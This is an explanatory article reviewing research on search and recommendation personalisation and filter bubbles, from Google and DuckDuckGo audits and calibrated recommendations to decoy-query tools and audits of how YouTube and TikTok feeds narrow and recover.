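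In a second experiment, the software repeated the queries on four consecutive days and compared each day's results with the first day's. With cookies, which allow a history to build up, 32–35% of Google's links changed. Without cookies, 28–41% changed. The similar figures do not support Akbar and colleagues' conclusion that search history markedly affects results. A likelier cause is the news, since the queries included "corona virus" and "stimulus check" in the first summer of the pandemic. News-driven changes could also account for some of the 37% in the first experiment, which had no pair of identical runs to measure them.

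Their most useful finding for someone who wants more variety is that Google and DuckDuckGo shared only 2–8% of their first-page results. At that rate, two pages of ten results, one from each engine, contain at least 19 distinct results, compared with about 12 or 13 from two Google profiles as similar as those of the simulated voters. Adding a second search engine takes a minute, though the new results may be no better than those on Google's second page.

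### Why two profiles may return the same page

The most obvious reason two profiles return closely matching results is that they share a location. A sign of this is that both pages change when the user repeats the search from another town. If the second profile runs through Tor or a foreign server, the user may wrongly credit the profile with all the new results, when some may come from the apparent location. Repeating the search in the history-free browser with the same apparent location will show how many of them come from location alone.

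A search engine could also use a shared device or internet address to connect two browsers that have no cookies in common. DuckDuckGo suspected Google of doing this in 2018, but its test could not confirm it. A user can check by planting a distinctive interest in one profile. For example, they could read about bass fishing in that profile only for a few weeks, then search for "bass" in the other profile and in a history-free browser on a different network in the same town. If results about the fish move up in the other profile but not in the history-free browser, the search engine has probably connected the two profiles. One such result could be chance, so the test needs to be repeated with several topics.

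Separate browsers don't help if the operator combines the records. On Facebook, one account can have several profiles, each with its own friends and some of its own settings. (Users can keep their existing additional profiles but can no longer create new ones.) Yet Meta's *About additional Facebook profiles* states that the company uses "information from all of your profiles" to personalise what the person sees, including advertisements. Activity in one profile may lead to recommendations in another. If one profile's interests turn up in the other even when the user opens them on different devices and networks, that is a sign that the operator is combining the records. Separate accounts solve this problem if the operator allows them and doesn't link them.

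YouTube seems to keep more of a user's activity separate. In Android Authority's *You're not making the most of YouTube and YouTube Premium* (2025), the journalist Rita El Khoury explains that one Google account can hold up to 100 channels, each with its own watch history, search history and recommendations. A user adds a channel in YouTube's account settings and moves between channels with "Switch account". El Khoury watched dozens of videos about Budapest before a trip in April, and YouTube was still recommending videos about the city in August. She now has one channel for lasting interests, one for temporary interests, and one with its history switched off.

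El Khoury's account is one person's experience, and it cannot show what Google combines internally. People can also use separate profiles to narrow what they see, as El Khoury did to keep stray interests out of her main recommendations. Each channel may then become narrower, and the person gets the full range only by visiting all of them.

A browsing history may also be too thin to affect the results. In a third experiment, Akbar and colleagues had their software visit news sites in Germany, Australia, Canada and China and follow two random links on each. Neither Google's "Top Stories" nor DuckDuckGo's "Recent News" changed. By contrast, *Digital Gatekeeping* reported more variation on Google after only 20 page visits, so there is no agreed minimum. A history is too thin if the second profile's results differ from the baseline's no more than the results from two history-free browsers differ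 from each other.

Finally, a profile may have plenty of history without representing a real person, as when its searches come from the index of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Someone who builds a "conservative" or a "farmer" profile from what they imagine such people read will probably choose the best-known sites and the most predictable subjects. The user could have found the new results by typing the label into the search box. An actual farmer's history would also include searches about things like football, a bad knee and a daughter's wedding, and surprising results are more likely to come from searches that nobody would think to invent.

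### Borrowing recommendations from strangers

A system can borrow a real person's recommendations instead of inventing a person. For *OtherTube*, Bhuiyan, Bautista Isaza and colleagues (2022) built a browser extension that lets strangers exchange YouTube recommendations. Whenever a participant opened YouTube's home page, the extension copied the top two or three rows of recommended videos. From the next day, other participants could see these videos above their own recommendations.

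Each set of videos came with an anonymous profile showing a random name such as "amazedOtter4", a cartoon face, and whatever the person chose to reveal about their age group, gender, ethnicity or region. Participants could move on to another stranger, see more from the same one, or "pin" someone whose taste they liked. They could also delete videos they did not want to share. The extension never needed anyone's full watch history, because it passed on only YouTube's recommendations.

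The researchers had 41 people use it and fill in a survey every day for ten days, then interviewed 11 of them. Some participants developed new interests or rediscovered old ones, but others did not. Younger people used the strangers' recommendations more. Videos that seemed irrelevant put people off, and any borrowed profile is likely to have this drawback. Participants also learned how unusual their own interests were, and some felt a sense of belonging when they met a stranger who shared them.

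The new interests are better evidence of serendipity than a count of links, because they reflect what people came to value. But everyone in the study had to use the extension daily, so there was no comparison group, and some people might have found new interests in those ten days anyway. Bhuiyan and colleagues could have learned more by also showing people random videos, or videos from further down their own recommendations. Strangers' results for the same search would be much more alike than their recommended videos, so exchanging search results would probably offer fewer surprises.

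Apparently nobody has measured whether searching through several profiles leads to more lucky finds. Feuz and his colleagues counted changed results, Lai and Luczak-Roesch asked about relevance, and Bhuiyan and colleagues studied recommendations on a video site rather than search.

The benefit of a second profile would not be hard to test. For each query, software could take the new results from the second profile and an equal number of the next results from the user's own list. It would mix the two sets in random order, hide where each result came from, and ask the user which ones were both unexpected and valuable. If the second profile's results did no better, the user could gain as much by reading further down their own list.

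## How to broaden a single profile, and why small changes may not show

Broadening one profile is less trouble than running two. The search results then depend on how the ranking system treats the profile's mixture of interests, so adding a new interest may not change what the user sees.

### Three small cases

Suppose a person's history is 90% cycling and 10% opera, and a system shows the ten items the person is most likely to choose. The chance of choosing an item is its subject's share of the history multiplied by the item's popularity within that subject. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) works through the same problem with films at Netflix. In a public set of film ratings, people were about 2.1 times as likely to watch the most popular film in a genre as the tenth. If cycling and opera follow the same pattern, the tenth cycling item is still about 4.3 times (9/2.1) as likely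 to be chosen as the most popular opera item, because cycling's share of the history is nine times as large. All ten places therefore go to cycling.

Steck's hypothetical viewer, who had watched 70 romances and 30 action films, was recommended ten romances. The arithmetic is sound, because a system designed to be right as often as possible does best by always choosing the larger interest.

In this model, no opera items appear until opera makes up about 32% of the history. Someone whose history consists of 900 cycling pages and 100 opera pages would see no change until they had read 329 more opera pages. A separate opera profile would fill its page with opera from the start.

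Now suppose the history is half cycling and half opera, but the system stores it as one average. Many recommenders describe each item and each user by a list of numbers, called an embedding. They score an item by multiplying its numbers by the user's and adding up the results. With one number for cycling and one for opera, the average user is (0.5, 0.5), and the scores are:

| Item | One average profile (0.5, 0.5) | Cycling profile (1, 0) | Opera profile (0, 1) |
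|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cycling (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pure opera (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average profile puts the halfway item first, perhaps a feature on a tenor's charity bike ride, while each separate profile puts its own subject first. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the midpoint can land on something unrelated to any of the interests. In *PinnerSage*, Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues (2020) averaged the embeddings of three images from Pinterest, a site for saving pictures and ideas. The images reflected a user's interests in painting, shoes and science fiction, but the best match for the average was "energy boosting breakfast".

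Broadening a profile or adding a second one might not change the order of search results, because relevance to the query can outweigh fit with the profile. Suppose a result's score is its relevance plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for fitting the profile, and two pages have relevance scores of 0.8 and 0.5. Even if the less relevant page fits the profile perfectly and the other doesn't fit at all, the less relevant page scores 0.6 and the other 0.8, so no change to the profile can reverse their order. Only pages whose relevance scores differ by less than 0.1 can swap places.

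Google's results changed little when Hoang, Spognardi and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, tried to make new Google accounts look like those of football fans. After 134 searches about AC Milan and Inter Milan, they used the accounts to run deliberately vague queries such as "next match" and "home stadium". Results differed for 6 of 25 queries, but none of the differences related to the two clubs. They then used two more accounts to search for 400 keywords about one team over 72 hours, and the results for the vague queries still changed little. The researchers only ran searches, whereas a real fan would also open pages, so the experiment may understate the effect of a fan's history.

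### Keeping minor interests in proportion

Steck's answer to the first case was to calibrate the list, which means giving each interest roughly the share of places that it has in the history. The system starts with its usual ranking and then picks the list with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × total of the items' predicted scores − λ × miscalibration

The operator chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1. Miscalibration measures how far the list departs from the history:

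miscalibration = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

Here p₁ is the first subject's share of the history and q₁ is its share of the list, adjusted slightly so that q is never zero. For the 90/10 history, a list of ten cycling items has a miscalibration of 0.37, a list of nine cycling items and one opera item has 0, and a list of eight cycling items and two opera items has 0.04. Leaving out a minor interest therefore raises miscalibration far more than doubling its share of the list.

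This makes small changes to a history much more visible. If λ is close to 1, an interest that makes up 2% of the history gets one place in ten, but an interest at 1% gets none. About 20 opera pages alongside the 900 on cycling would be enough, compared with 429 in the uncalibrated system. An operator may be more cautious with short histories, because a couple of stray clicks can make up 10% of them. *Towards Confidence-aware Calibrated Recommendation* (2022) argues against calibrating everyone to the same degree regardless of how much history they have.

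Calibration reduces accuracy to some extent. Steck tested it on about 10 million film choices by 140,000 people, holding back 1% of the choices to see whether the system could predict them. With λ at 0.5, the average miscalibration of the top ten fell from 0.68 to 0.27, while the share of held-back films that appeared in the top ten fell only from 20.9% to 19.9%. With λ at 0.99, miscalibration fell to 0.05, but the share of held-back films fell to 9.0%. The loss was much smaller in the top 50, so Steck suggested leaving the first few places mostly unchanged and covering minor interests further down.

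Part of this loss comes from counting every correct prediction equally. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a viewer who will watch only one film, so the list needs only one good match. Under simple assumptions about how much people enjoy films, the best list is then proportional. A tenth romance adds little to the other nine, whereas a first action film is useful on evenings when the viewer wants action. Someone searching for one good page is in a similar position.

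Calibration preserves the variety in a user's history but doesn't add to it. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, note that it can even reduce variety for someone whose history covers a single subject. Steck also warned that lists that mirror past interests may keep users in their filter bubbles. He proposed adding a share of every genre to the target, including genres the user has never tried. Without that addition, users have to supply the variety themselves.

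There is little evidence on how people respond. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed 53 papers, of which 88% used only recorded data and one reported a test on a live service. That test balanced popular and obscure items rather than different subjects. It found that the service could promote less popular items without losing clicks.

*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as widely used in industry and presents a version that Spotify put on its home page in March 2025. Most listening on Spotify is to music, which tends to crowd out podcasts. Spotify's system predicts the best mix of the two from the user's past listening and circumstances such as the time of day and the device. In a live test against Steck's method with 90 days of history, people played podcasts 36.6% more often per recommendation shown, and total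 listening time rose by 1.28%.

Such a system makes a profile harder to broaden, because what someone plays on a laptop on Sunday may have little influence on what their phone offers on Monday morning. On other services, the user's history may not affect the mix of content types at all. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Xi et al., 2025) mentions multinomial blending, a method from Amazon Music. Feijer and colleagues describe it as drawing content types at random in fixed proportions.

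### Storing several interests per user

Calibration doesn't solve the problem of the average profile, because a system that stores only an average may never find good opera items to put in the list. Pinterest introduced PinnerSage to deal with this. Instead of averaging across interests, it groups similar items from everything a user saved or clicked in the past 90 days. A light user might have 3–5 groups and a heavy user 75–100. PinnerSage represents each group by the item closest to the rest, so the representative can't be something the user never saved or clicked, such as an energy-boosting breakfast.

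Each group of actions has an importance score that rises with the number of actions and gives recent ones more weight. The system picks up to three groups at random each time, favouring the important ones, and recommends items similar to each. A new interest therefore appears on some visits and not others. If a person has ten equally important groups and one is opera, the system picks opera 30% of the time. Someone who has just started reading about opera and sees none the next day may need to look several more times before concluding that nothing has changed.

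Pal and colleagues compared PinnerSage with a single average in live tests that showed both groups of users the same number of recommendations. PinnerSage raised saves and clicks by 4% on the home feed and by 20% on shopping recommendations. They attribute the gains to better and more varied recommendations, but they didn't ask users whether anything had surprised them.

*Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025), a paper from Pinterest, combines interests that a model infers from behaviour with named interests such as "education". For one randomly chosen user, a single embedding failed to cover all the interests. The behavioural model used several embeddings but still missed "education", which the named interests restored. This is only one user, but the example shows that even a multi-interest system can overlook an interest in a user's history.

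These systems do much of what separate profiles do, but within one account. *A comparison of calibrated and intent-aware recommendations* (2019) found on two datasets that dividing a profile into subprofiles gave the most accurate recommendations and the best balance between relevance and diversity. Separate profiles still give each interest a whole page of results instead of a share of one. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's web search uses either design.

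### Broadening by reading and searching

The most direct way to broaden a profile is to keep searching for new subjects and opening the results. Degeling and Herrmann (2016), in *Your Interests According to Google*, argue that a broader profile increases the chance of serendipity. They tested how many extra pages it takes to broaden the profile itself, using the interests Google inferred for advertising.

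The researchers collected lists of about 100 links posted by each of 506 users of the discussion site Reddit, and had software visit each list with a fresh browser. They then took the interests Google had inferred, as listed on its advertising settings page, and sorted them into 24 broad categories. Three months later they had the lists visited again, both unchanged and with extra pages. The table gives the averages per user for the repeat visit with unchanged lists and for random and targeted additions.

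| Pages added | Categories in the profile | Categories absent from the original profile |
|---|---|---|
| None, first visit | 8.25 | – |
| None, repeat visit | 7.38 | 1.29 |
| 25 random pages | 7.41 | 1.90 |
| 25 pages aimed at the five least likely categories | 7.60 | 2.29 |
| 50 pages aimed at the ten least likely categories | 7.97 | 2.67 |

The repeat visit is the right comparison because the profiles changed even without added pages, overlapping with the originals by only 58%. Compared with the repeat visit, adding 25 random pages made the profile no broader, while adding 50 chosen pages broadened it by about 0.6 of a category. The chosen pages worked better because the researchers had first checked which sites led Google to assign which interests. Ordinary users can't easily do this, but they can concentrate on one or two new subjects instead of spreading 25 visits over 25 topics.

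The software made all its visits within hours, spending a minute on each page without clicking on anything, so weeks of real reading might have had more effect. Advertising interests may also have little to do with how Google ranks search results. Months of browsing had only a small effect on the search results of the simulated voters of 2020.

A broadened profile also needs upkeep. PinnerSage uses only the last 90 days of activity, so an interest disappears from the profile if the user doesn't return to it in that time. This limit helps someone who wants to replace old habits, because 900 cycling pages from last year no longer count. A search engine may keep its records for much longer.

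Telling the system about an interest can be much faster where the service allows it. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a video recommender that shows users their interests in plain words and lets them correct the list. When users declared new interests, the system showed them a matching video the same day for 79.6% of those interests. Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate, and 41% of the interests they rejected came from videos they had watched without being interested. Users who deliberately broaden a profile rely on the same mistake, because they want the system to treat dutiful reading as a real interest.

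### Decoy queries

A browser extension called TrackMeNot can do the searching instead, by sending a search engine queries the user never typed. Its developers released it in 2006 to hide users' real interests among false ones, after the internet company AOL had published the search records of about 650,000 people. In *TrackMeNot*, Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011) describe a redesigned version that submits words from news feed headlines as searches. It imitates a person's typing and clicks, although it never loads the pages it clicks on. By default it sends three queries an hour to each search engine while the browser is open.

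Only one of TrackMeNot's two modes broadens a profile. In the simpler mode, the decoy queries cover the same broad topics as the user's real ones, which hides the individual queries but doesn't widen the range of topics. In the other mode, the user picks feeds on additional topics. Someone who installs TrackMeNot to escape a filter bubble therefore needs the second mode, with feeds on subjects they don't usually follow.

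Toubiana and colleagues tested the effect on eight new accounts at Yahoo!, which they chose because it showed users the interests it had inferred. Each account sent about 180 queries on two random topics. On average, an account's profile included 44% of the categories belonging to its two topics, but these made up only 20% of the categories in the profile. Queries meant to suggest an interest in government and the military contained many country names, and Yahoo! mostly filed them under travel.

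The decoys clearly affected the profiles, but the test conditions favoured them. The accounts had no real history for the decoys to compete with, and they sent three queries a minute. At the default rate, 180 queries would take 60 hours with the browser open. The researchers also checked only the list of interests, so the test doesn't show whether anyone's search results would have changed.

A search engine could make decoys useless by identifying and ignoring them. Toubiana and colleagues report an earlier attack in which a machine-learning filter identified TrackMeNot's queries very well, but also mistook about half of the real queries for decoys. A search engine that used such a filter would lose much of what it knew about its users. After that attack, the developers added more feeds and expected the same attack to work less well on the new version.

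Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, exploited a different weakness. People often run several related searches, while TrackMeNot chose its queries at random, so the largest group of queries with similar meanings was likely to be human. The researchers logged real and decoy queries on three computers and labelled the largest group in each of four sets as real:

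| Queries in the set | Share of labelled queries that were real | Share of all real queries found |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 100% | 14.7% |
| 131 | 100% | 25% |
| 305 | 86.7% | 18.8% |
| 600 | 12.5% | 6.7% |

The perfect scores came from groups of five and ten queries, and the method failed on the largest set, where the decoys had formed groups of their own. But the researchers used a simple tool that compared phrases word by word. Current language models are much better at comparing the meaning of whole phrases, so an operator could probably separate the queries more easily today.

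Degeling and Herrmann found no sign that Google filtered out their artificial visits, even though their software's behaviour would have been easy to spot. They thought Google had little reason to do so while so few people used such tools. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) proposes a newer tool that generates decoys by systematically combining types of query instead of drawing on news feeds.

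Even if no filter removes them, decoy searches have a drawback as a way to broaden a profile, because the user never sees the pages they bring up. Any benefit has to come later, through changes to the results of the user's own searches. Someone who runs the same 180 searches by hand may find something valuable along the way, even if the profile never changes.

### Submitting one another's queries

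In a query-swapping protocol, each member of a group submits other members' queries from their own account or browser and passes the results back. The search engine then records a history for each member that reflects several real people's interests rather than invented ones.

Swapping queries with other people changes results in two ways. Their queries broaden the user's history, and the user's own query is sent under someone else's history. The second effect is immediate because that history already exists. GoogleSharing, a browser extension, did something similar by sending users' searches through shared servers with a pool of Google cookies. Toubiana and colleagues, who describe it, thought it very likely that users would get results personalised for other people in the pool, but they report no measurement of this.

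Those results may differ less than users hope. A pool that mixes hundreds of people's searches could resemble an average user's profile, with no interests strong enough to bring up unusual pages. The profile of a stranger with one strong interest would be more useful, but only for queries related to that interest. Swapping also puts other people's searches into the user's record, including any that are embarrassing or illegal.

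### Random topics and opposing views

Adding random topics and adding opposing views change different parts of a profile. If someone reads a lot in favour of nuclear power, adding pages about opera and gardening gives their profile new subjects, which may bring more variety to a news feed or to the results for an ambiguous query. But when they search for "nuclear power", the order of the results stays the same, because pages for and against it match the new interests equally badly.

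Reading articles against nuclear power might not help either. If the system records only subjects, it counts those articles as more interest in nuclear power, and the profile becomes narrower. Degeling and Herrmann's 24 categories could not have shown this change. A list calibrated by subject would give the topic its usual share without balancing the two sides.

Opposing articles can affect the ranking if the system records something that differs between the sides, such as words that only opponents use or the websites they publish on. Websites are more promising because Google boosted sites that the simulated voters had already visited. Someone who wants to see the other side's arguments should therefore return regularly to a few of its better publications instead of opening single articles on many sites. Those publications also need to be prominent enough to rank near the first page without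 the boost.

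## How to tell whether a changed history works: tests on video platforms

A profile affects a video feed more than it affects web search results, because a feed has no query. Tests on video platforms therefore show what a changed history can do when the ranking depends heavily on it, but not what the same change would do on Google.

As in tests of search, the tester needs a control, here an account whose history stays the same. Not all of the tests below had one.

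### Forty false videos, then forty corrections

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, describe how they led simulated accounts into misinformation and tried to lead them out again. They chose five false claims: that the US authorities knew of or staged the 9/11 attacks, that NASA faked the moon landing, that aircraft trails contain dangerous chemicals ("chemtrails"), that the earth is flat, and that vaccines are harmful. Each account worked on one claim, in these steps:

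1. It ran five searches on the topic, such as "9/11 conspiracy" or "flat earth proof", to record the starting point.
2. It watched 40 popular videos promoting the claim, for up to 30 minutes each, and saved the recommendations beside each video.
3. After every second video it repeated the five searches, waiting 20 minutes after each one to avoid carry-over.
4. It watched 40 videos debunking the claim, with the same searches and records.
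5. It deleted its history, so that the team could use the account again.

The team ran each scenario ten times, because a trial had shown that accounts performing identical actions shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. The ten runs were done in parallel, and each topic took five days on average.

The researchers then labelled videos by hand: 1 for promoting the claim, 0 for neutral and −1 for debunking it. The misinformation score of a set of recommendations is the average of its labels. For search results, a video counts for more the higher it ranks:

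search score = (x₁ × n + x₂ × (n − 1) + … + xₙ × 1) / (n × (n + 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of results, x₁ the label of the first result, x₂ the label of the second, and so on. A page with one promoting video and nine neutral ones scores 10/55, or 0.18, if the promoting video comes first, and 0.02 if it comes last. The table gives the average scores for the top ten search results and the top ten recommendations.

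| Topic | Search: start | Search: after promoting videos | Search: after debunking videos | Recommendations: start | Recommendations: after promoting videos | Recommendations: after debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
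| Moon landing | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| All topics | −0.39 | −0.42 | −0.46 | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.27 |

Watching 40 videos that promoted conspiracy theories did not measurably increase the misinformation in YouTube search results. The only significant change was for flat earth, where the results contained less misinformation than before. Tomlein and colleagues concluded that a history of conspiracy videos does not put people in a filter bubble when they search on YouTube, and the figures support this conclusion.

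They also concluded that debunking videos improve search results, because the scores for every topic except 9/11 were significantly better at the end than at the start. This is less certain, because the overall score fell by 0.03 during the promoting phase and by 0.04 during the debunking phase, and a steady change on YouTube over the five days would produce the same pattern. An account that ran the same searches without watching any videos would have shown whether that was the cause.

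Recommendations changed much more. For 9/11, the share of promoting videos rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13% after the debunking videos. For vaccines, it rose from 2% to 13%, then fell to zero. Only in these two topics did the promoting phase make recommendations significantly worse. The debunking phase significantly improved them in every topic except the moon landing. In the team's trial runs, a bubble sometimes appeared after 20 videos and sometimes only after 30 or more.

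Part of the recovery may come from the video on the screen rather than the changed history. The researchers scored the recommendations beside the last two videos of each phase, so the final scores come from lists shown beside debunking videos, and YouTube could have chosen those lists to match. In the team's follow-up, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2023) report that the bubble effect dropped suddenly once the accounts began watching debunking videos. They took this as a sign that recommendations depend strongly on context. Such a sudden change might also vanish as soon as the person opens a different kind of video.

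A better misinformation score does not mean more variety, either. By the end of the flat-earth runs, 48% of the recommendations were debunking videos, up from 19% at the start. The recommendations were more accurate, but nearly half were still about whether the earth is flat.

### YouTube's own controls

A viewer who wants to change a feed can also tell YouTube what to leave out. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) tested the available controls in August 2022 with 140 simulated accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, then repeated a single action 40 times. The topics were the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the American political left and the political right.

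This design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier one. Some accounts only reloaded the home page in the second phase, which shows what would have happened anyway. When the researchers collected recommendations beside a video, each account opened the same video every time, so the choice of video could not cause the change in recommendations.

The 40 videos raised the topic's share of the home page from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. The researchers avoid the word "bubble" because the topic never filled more than half of the page on average. Although the home pages narrowed in subject, many of the new recommendations came from unfamiliar sources. For accounts that watched the political left, 26% of home page recommendations came from left-wing channels the account had never watched and only 2% from left-wing channels it had.

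The next table shows how the topic's share of the home page changed in the second phase. Each topic's result comes from five accounts with ten recommendations each.

| Action, repeated 40 times | Average change in the topic's share | Topics with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Only reload the home page | +32% | 0 of 4 |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% | 2 of 4 |
| Dislike a video watched earlier | −45% | 2 of 4 |
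| Delete a video from the watch history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| Click "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | −30% | 2 of 4 |

Of these methods, watching neutral news is the closest to broadening a profile. It reduced the old topic, but watching 40 videos of up to half an hour each reduced it less than clicking "Not interested" 40 times. Clicking removes a subject but doesn't let the user choose what replaces it, which is a drawback for someone seeking variety. The study measured how much of the old topic remained, not how varied the home page became.

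"Don't recommend channel" removed almost everything from the rejected channels, but 16–24% of the home page still came from other channels on the same topic. Liu, Wu and Resnick describe an earlier field study of real users in which this button was the most effective at preventing similar recommendations. The ranking may differ because real users clicked on many kinds of unwanted videos.

None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. This strengthens the suspicion that the recovery in the 2021 study came largely from the video on the screen. Someone checking whether a changed history works should therefore look at the home page or open the same video each time.

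The buttons also help only people who know about them. In a survey of American adults that accompanied the test, 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. The researchers measured the effects immediately after the 40 actions, so they could not say whether the topic would return later.

### Whether deleting a history resets the account

Tomlein and colleagues reused their accounts, so they first checked that deleting the history worked. They watched five videos on each of a few topics, deleted everything with Google's reset button, and compared the home page, recommendations and search results. They found no trace of the videos.

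Five videos are too few for a strong test. If a bubble takes 20 or 30 videos to appear, the deletion may have had little to remove.

Deleting videos one at a time had mixed results. The accounts that did this had watched about 40 videos and made 40 deletions, which should have emptied or nearly emptied their histories. Alt-right and political-left videos disappeared from their home pages, and political-right videos fell from 24% to 4%. But antitheist videos only fell from 32% to 24%, and most of those that remained came from channels whose videos the accounts had deleted. With 50 recommendations per topic, that exception could be partly chance. Deleting videos one at a time may also work differently from using Google's reset button. Anyone who clears a history to start again can check whether it still affects recommendations by comparing the home page with that of a new account.

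### A viewer who reverses their tastes

Simulated accounts that watch every video on a list behave unlike most people. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*PersonaAct*, 2026) instead trained AI agents to imitate two real viewers of short videos. They recorded what the two people watched over 27 sessions, had software interview them about their tastes, and trained a model for each to predict how long that person would watch a given video. They then ran the agents on three large Chinese video platforms, Bilibili, Douyin (TikTok's counterpart in China) and Kuaishou.

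To measure narrowing, the researchers started new accounts on Bilibili and counted the categories among every 50 successive videos. After 800 videos, the number had fallen by 20% for the first viewer and 40% for the second. At their average viewing times, this would have taken the first viewer under two hours and the second nearly five. The second viewer watched each video for longer on average, which might explain part of the steeper fall.

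The researchers don't describe a comparison account that watched videos at random. A platform that has no data on a new user may start with an unusually wide mix, so some of the decline may come from the end of this trial period.

To see whether a viewer could get out again, the agents watched 400 videos in character and then 400 with their tastes reversed. If an agent would normally have watched a video for longer than 90% of the others, it now watched for a time near the bottom tenth of its range, and the other way round. The escape score compares the mix of categories in the two phases:

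escape score = ½ × (p₁ log₂(p₁/m₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/m₂) + …) + ½ × (q₁ log₂(q₁/m₁) + q₂ log₂(q₂/m₂) + …)

Here p₁ is the first category's share before the reversal, q₁ its share afterwards, and m₁ the average of the two. The score is 0 if the mix stays the same and 1 if the two phases have no category in common.

| Platform | First viewer's escape score | Second viewer's escape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
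| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Zhao and colleagues interpret these figures as only a partial escape from the filter bubble. For the first viewer on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% of videos and two kinds of music performance became the top categories, but several of the old categories remained.

Even a large change in a feed can produce a low score. If a feed went from 80% comedy and 20% music to 20% comedy and 80% music, the score would be only 0.28. A score of 1 would require every old category to vanish, which few people would want. The scores also lack a baseline for ordinary variation, because the researchers report no escape score for an agent that kept its tastes throughout. Two halves of an unchanged feed would still differ somewhat.

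The comparison between platforms is more informative, at least for the second viewer, whose reversal changed Douyin's mix much less than Bilibili's. But two viewers are too few to rank the platforms for everyone. The test ended after the 400 reversed videos, so it also doesn't show whether the new mix would have lasted or moved further from the old one.

### Copied accounts on TikTok

The cleanest way to test a changed history is to copy an account, then change one copy and leave the other alone. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to copy accounts on TikTok's mobile app. They recorded the messages the app sends to report what an account has watched, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them to TikTok. Four copies of a cooking-focused account then received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more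 than new accounts did.

The main test had three phases of 200 videos each, on cooking, fitness or sports betting. In the first phase, an account watched 25 videos found by searching, then went through the "For You" feed, watching every video on its topic and skipping the rest. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness.

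The second phase used copies of the account to test two ways of removing the topic from the feed. Some copies skipped the topic's videos, from which TikTok can only infer a lack of interest. Others watched them and then marked them "Not interested". In a preliminary test with cooking, the topic's share was 30.5% for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no interest in cooking. Across the 15 runs of the main test, both methods reduced the topic's share, and the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten.

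The third phase tested whether the change lasted. Half of the accounts went back to watching the topic, and the researchers counted a relapse if such an account was then shown significantly more of the topic than one that kept rejecting it. After skipping, accounts relapsed in 11 of 15 runs (all five for cooking, four for fitness and two for betting). After "Not interested", they relapsed in five (two each for cooking and fitness, and one for betting).

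The test does not show that TikTok retained information about the old interest, although the word "relapse" suggests it did. A new account that began watching cooking videos would also get more of them. To find out, the researchers would have needed to include such an account in the third phase and check whether the accounts with an earlier interest in cooking got cooking videos faster than it did.

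For someone broadening a feed, the results on skipping matter most. A person who adds opera to a history but then skips most of the opera videos sends TikTok the same signal that halved the cooking videos. The new interest will stay in the feed only if the person keeps watching videos about it. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that the effects may be weaker for real users, who have several interests and are less persistent than software.

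### Two interests in one account

Persistence may not be enough when a new interest competes with a popular one. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States, each for about an hour a day. When an AI model judged that a video suited an account, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it.

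In September 2025, 32 of the accounts started by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on a disputed subject: the flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics. They then used the feed for 15 days. Videos matching either interest soon made up about 70% of what TikTok showed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. Even US politics got only a small share. Watching another 25 videos on the disputed subject after three days made almost no difference.

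This is a direct test of a broadened profile, and the histories began with both interests equally represented. As with calibration and averaging, the ranking system determined how much of the mixture remained in the recommendations. There may also have been a feedback loop. The accounts could like only what TikTok showed them, so they liked more cooking videos as TikTok showed them more.

Another 32 accounts started with the disputed subject alone, but welcomed any cooking videos that appeared. The totals for the eight accounts on each subject were very different:

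| Disputed subject | Videos on it over 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Political videos took over the feed within about a day and stayed at roughly 60–80% of it. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos outnumbered them after five days. Cooking videos also took over the feeds of the climate and vaccination accounts, but more slowly.

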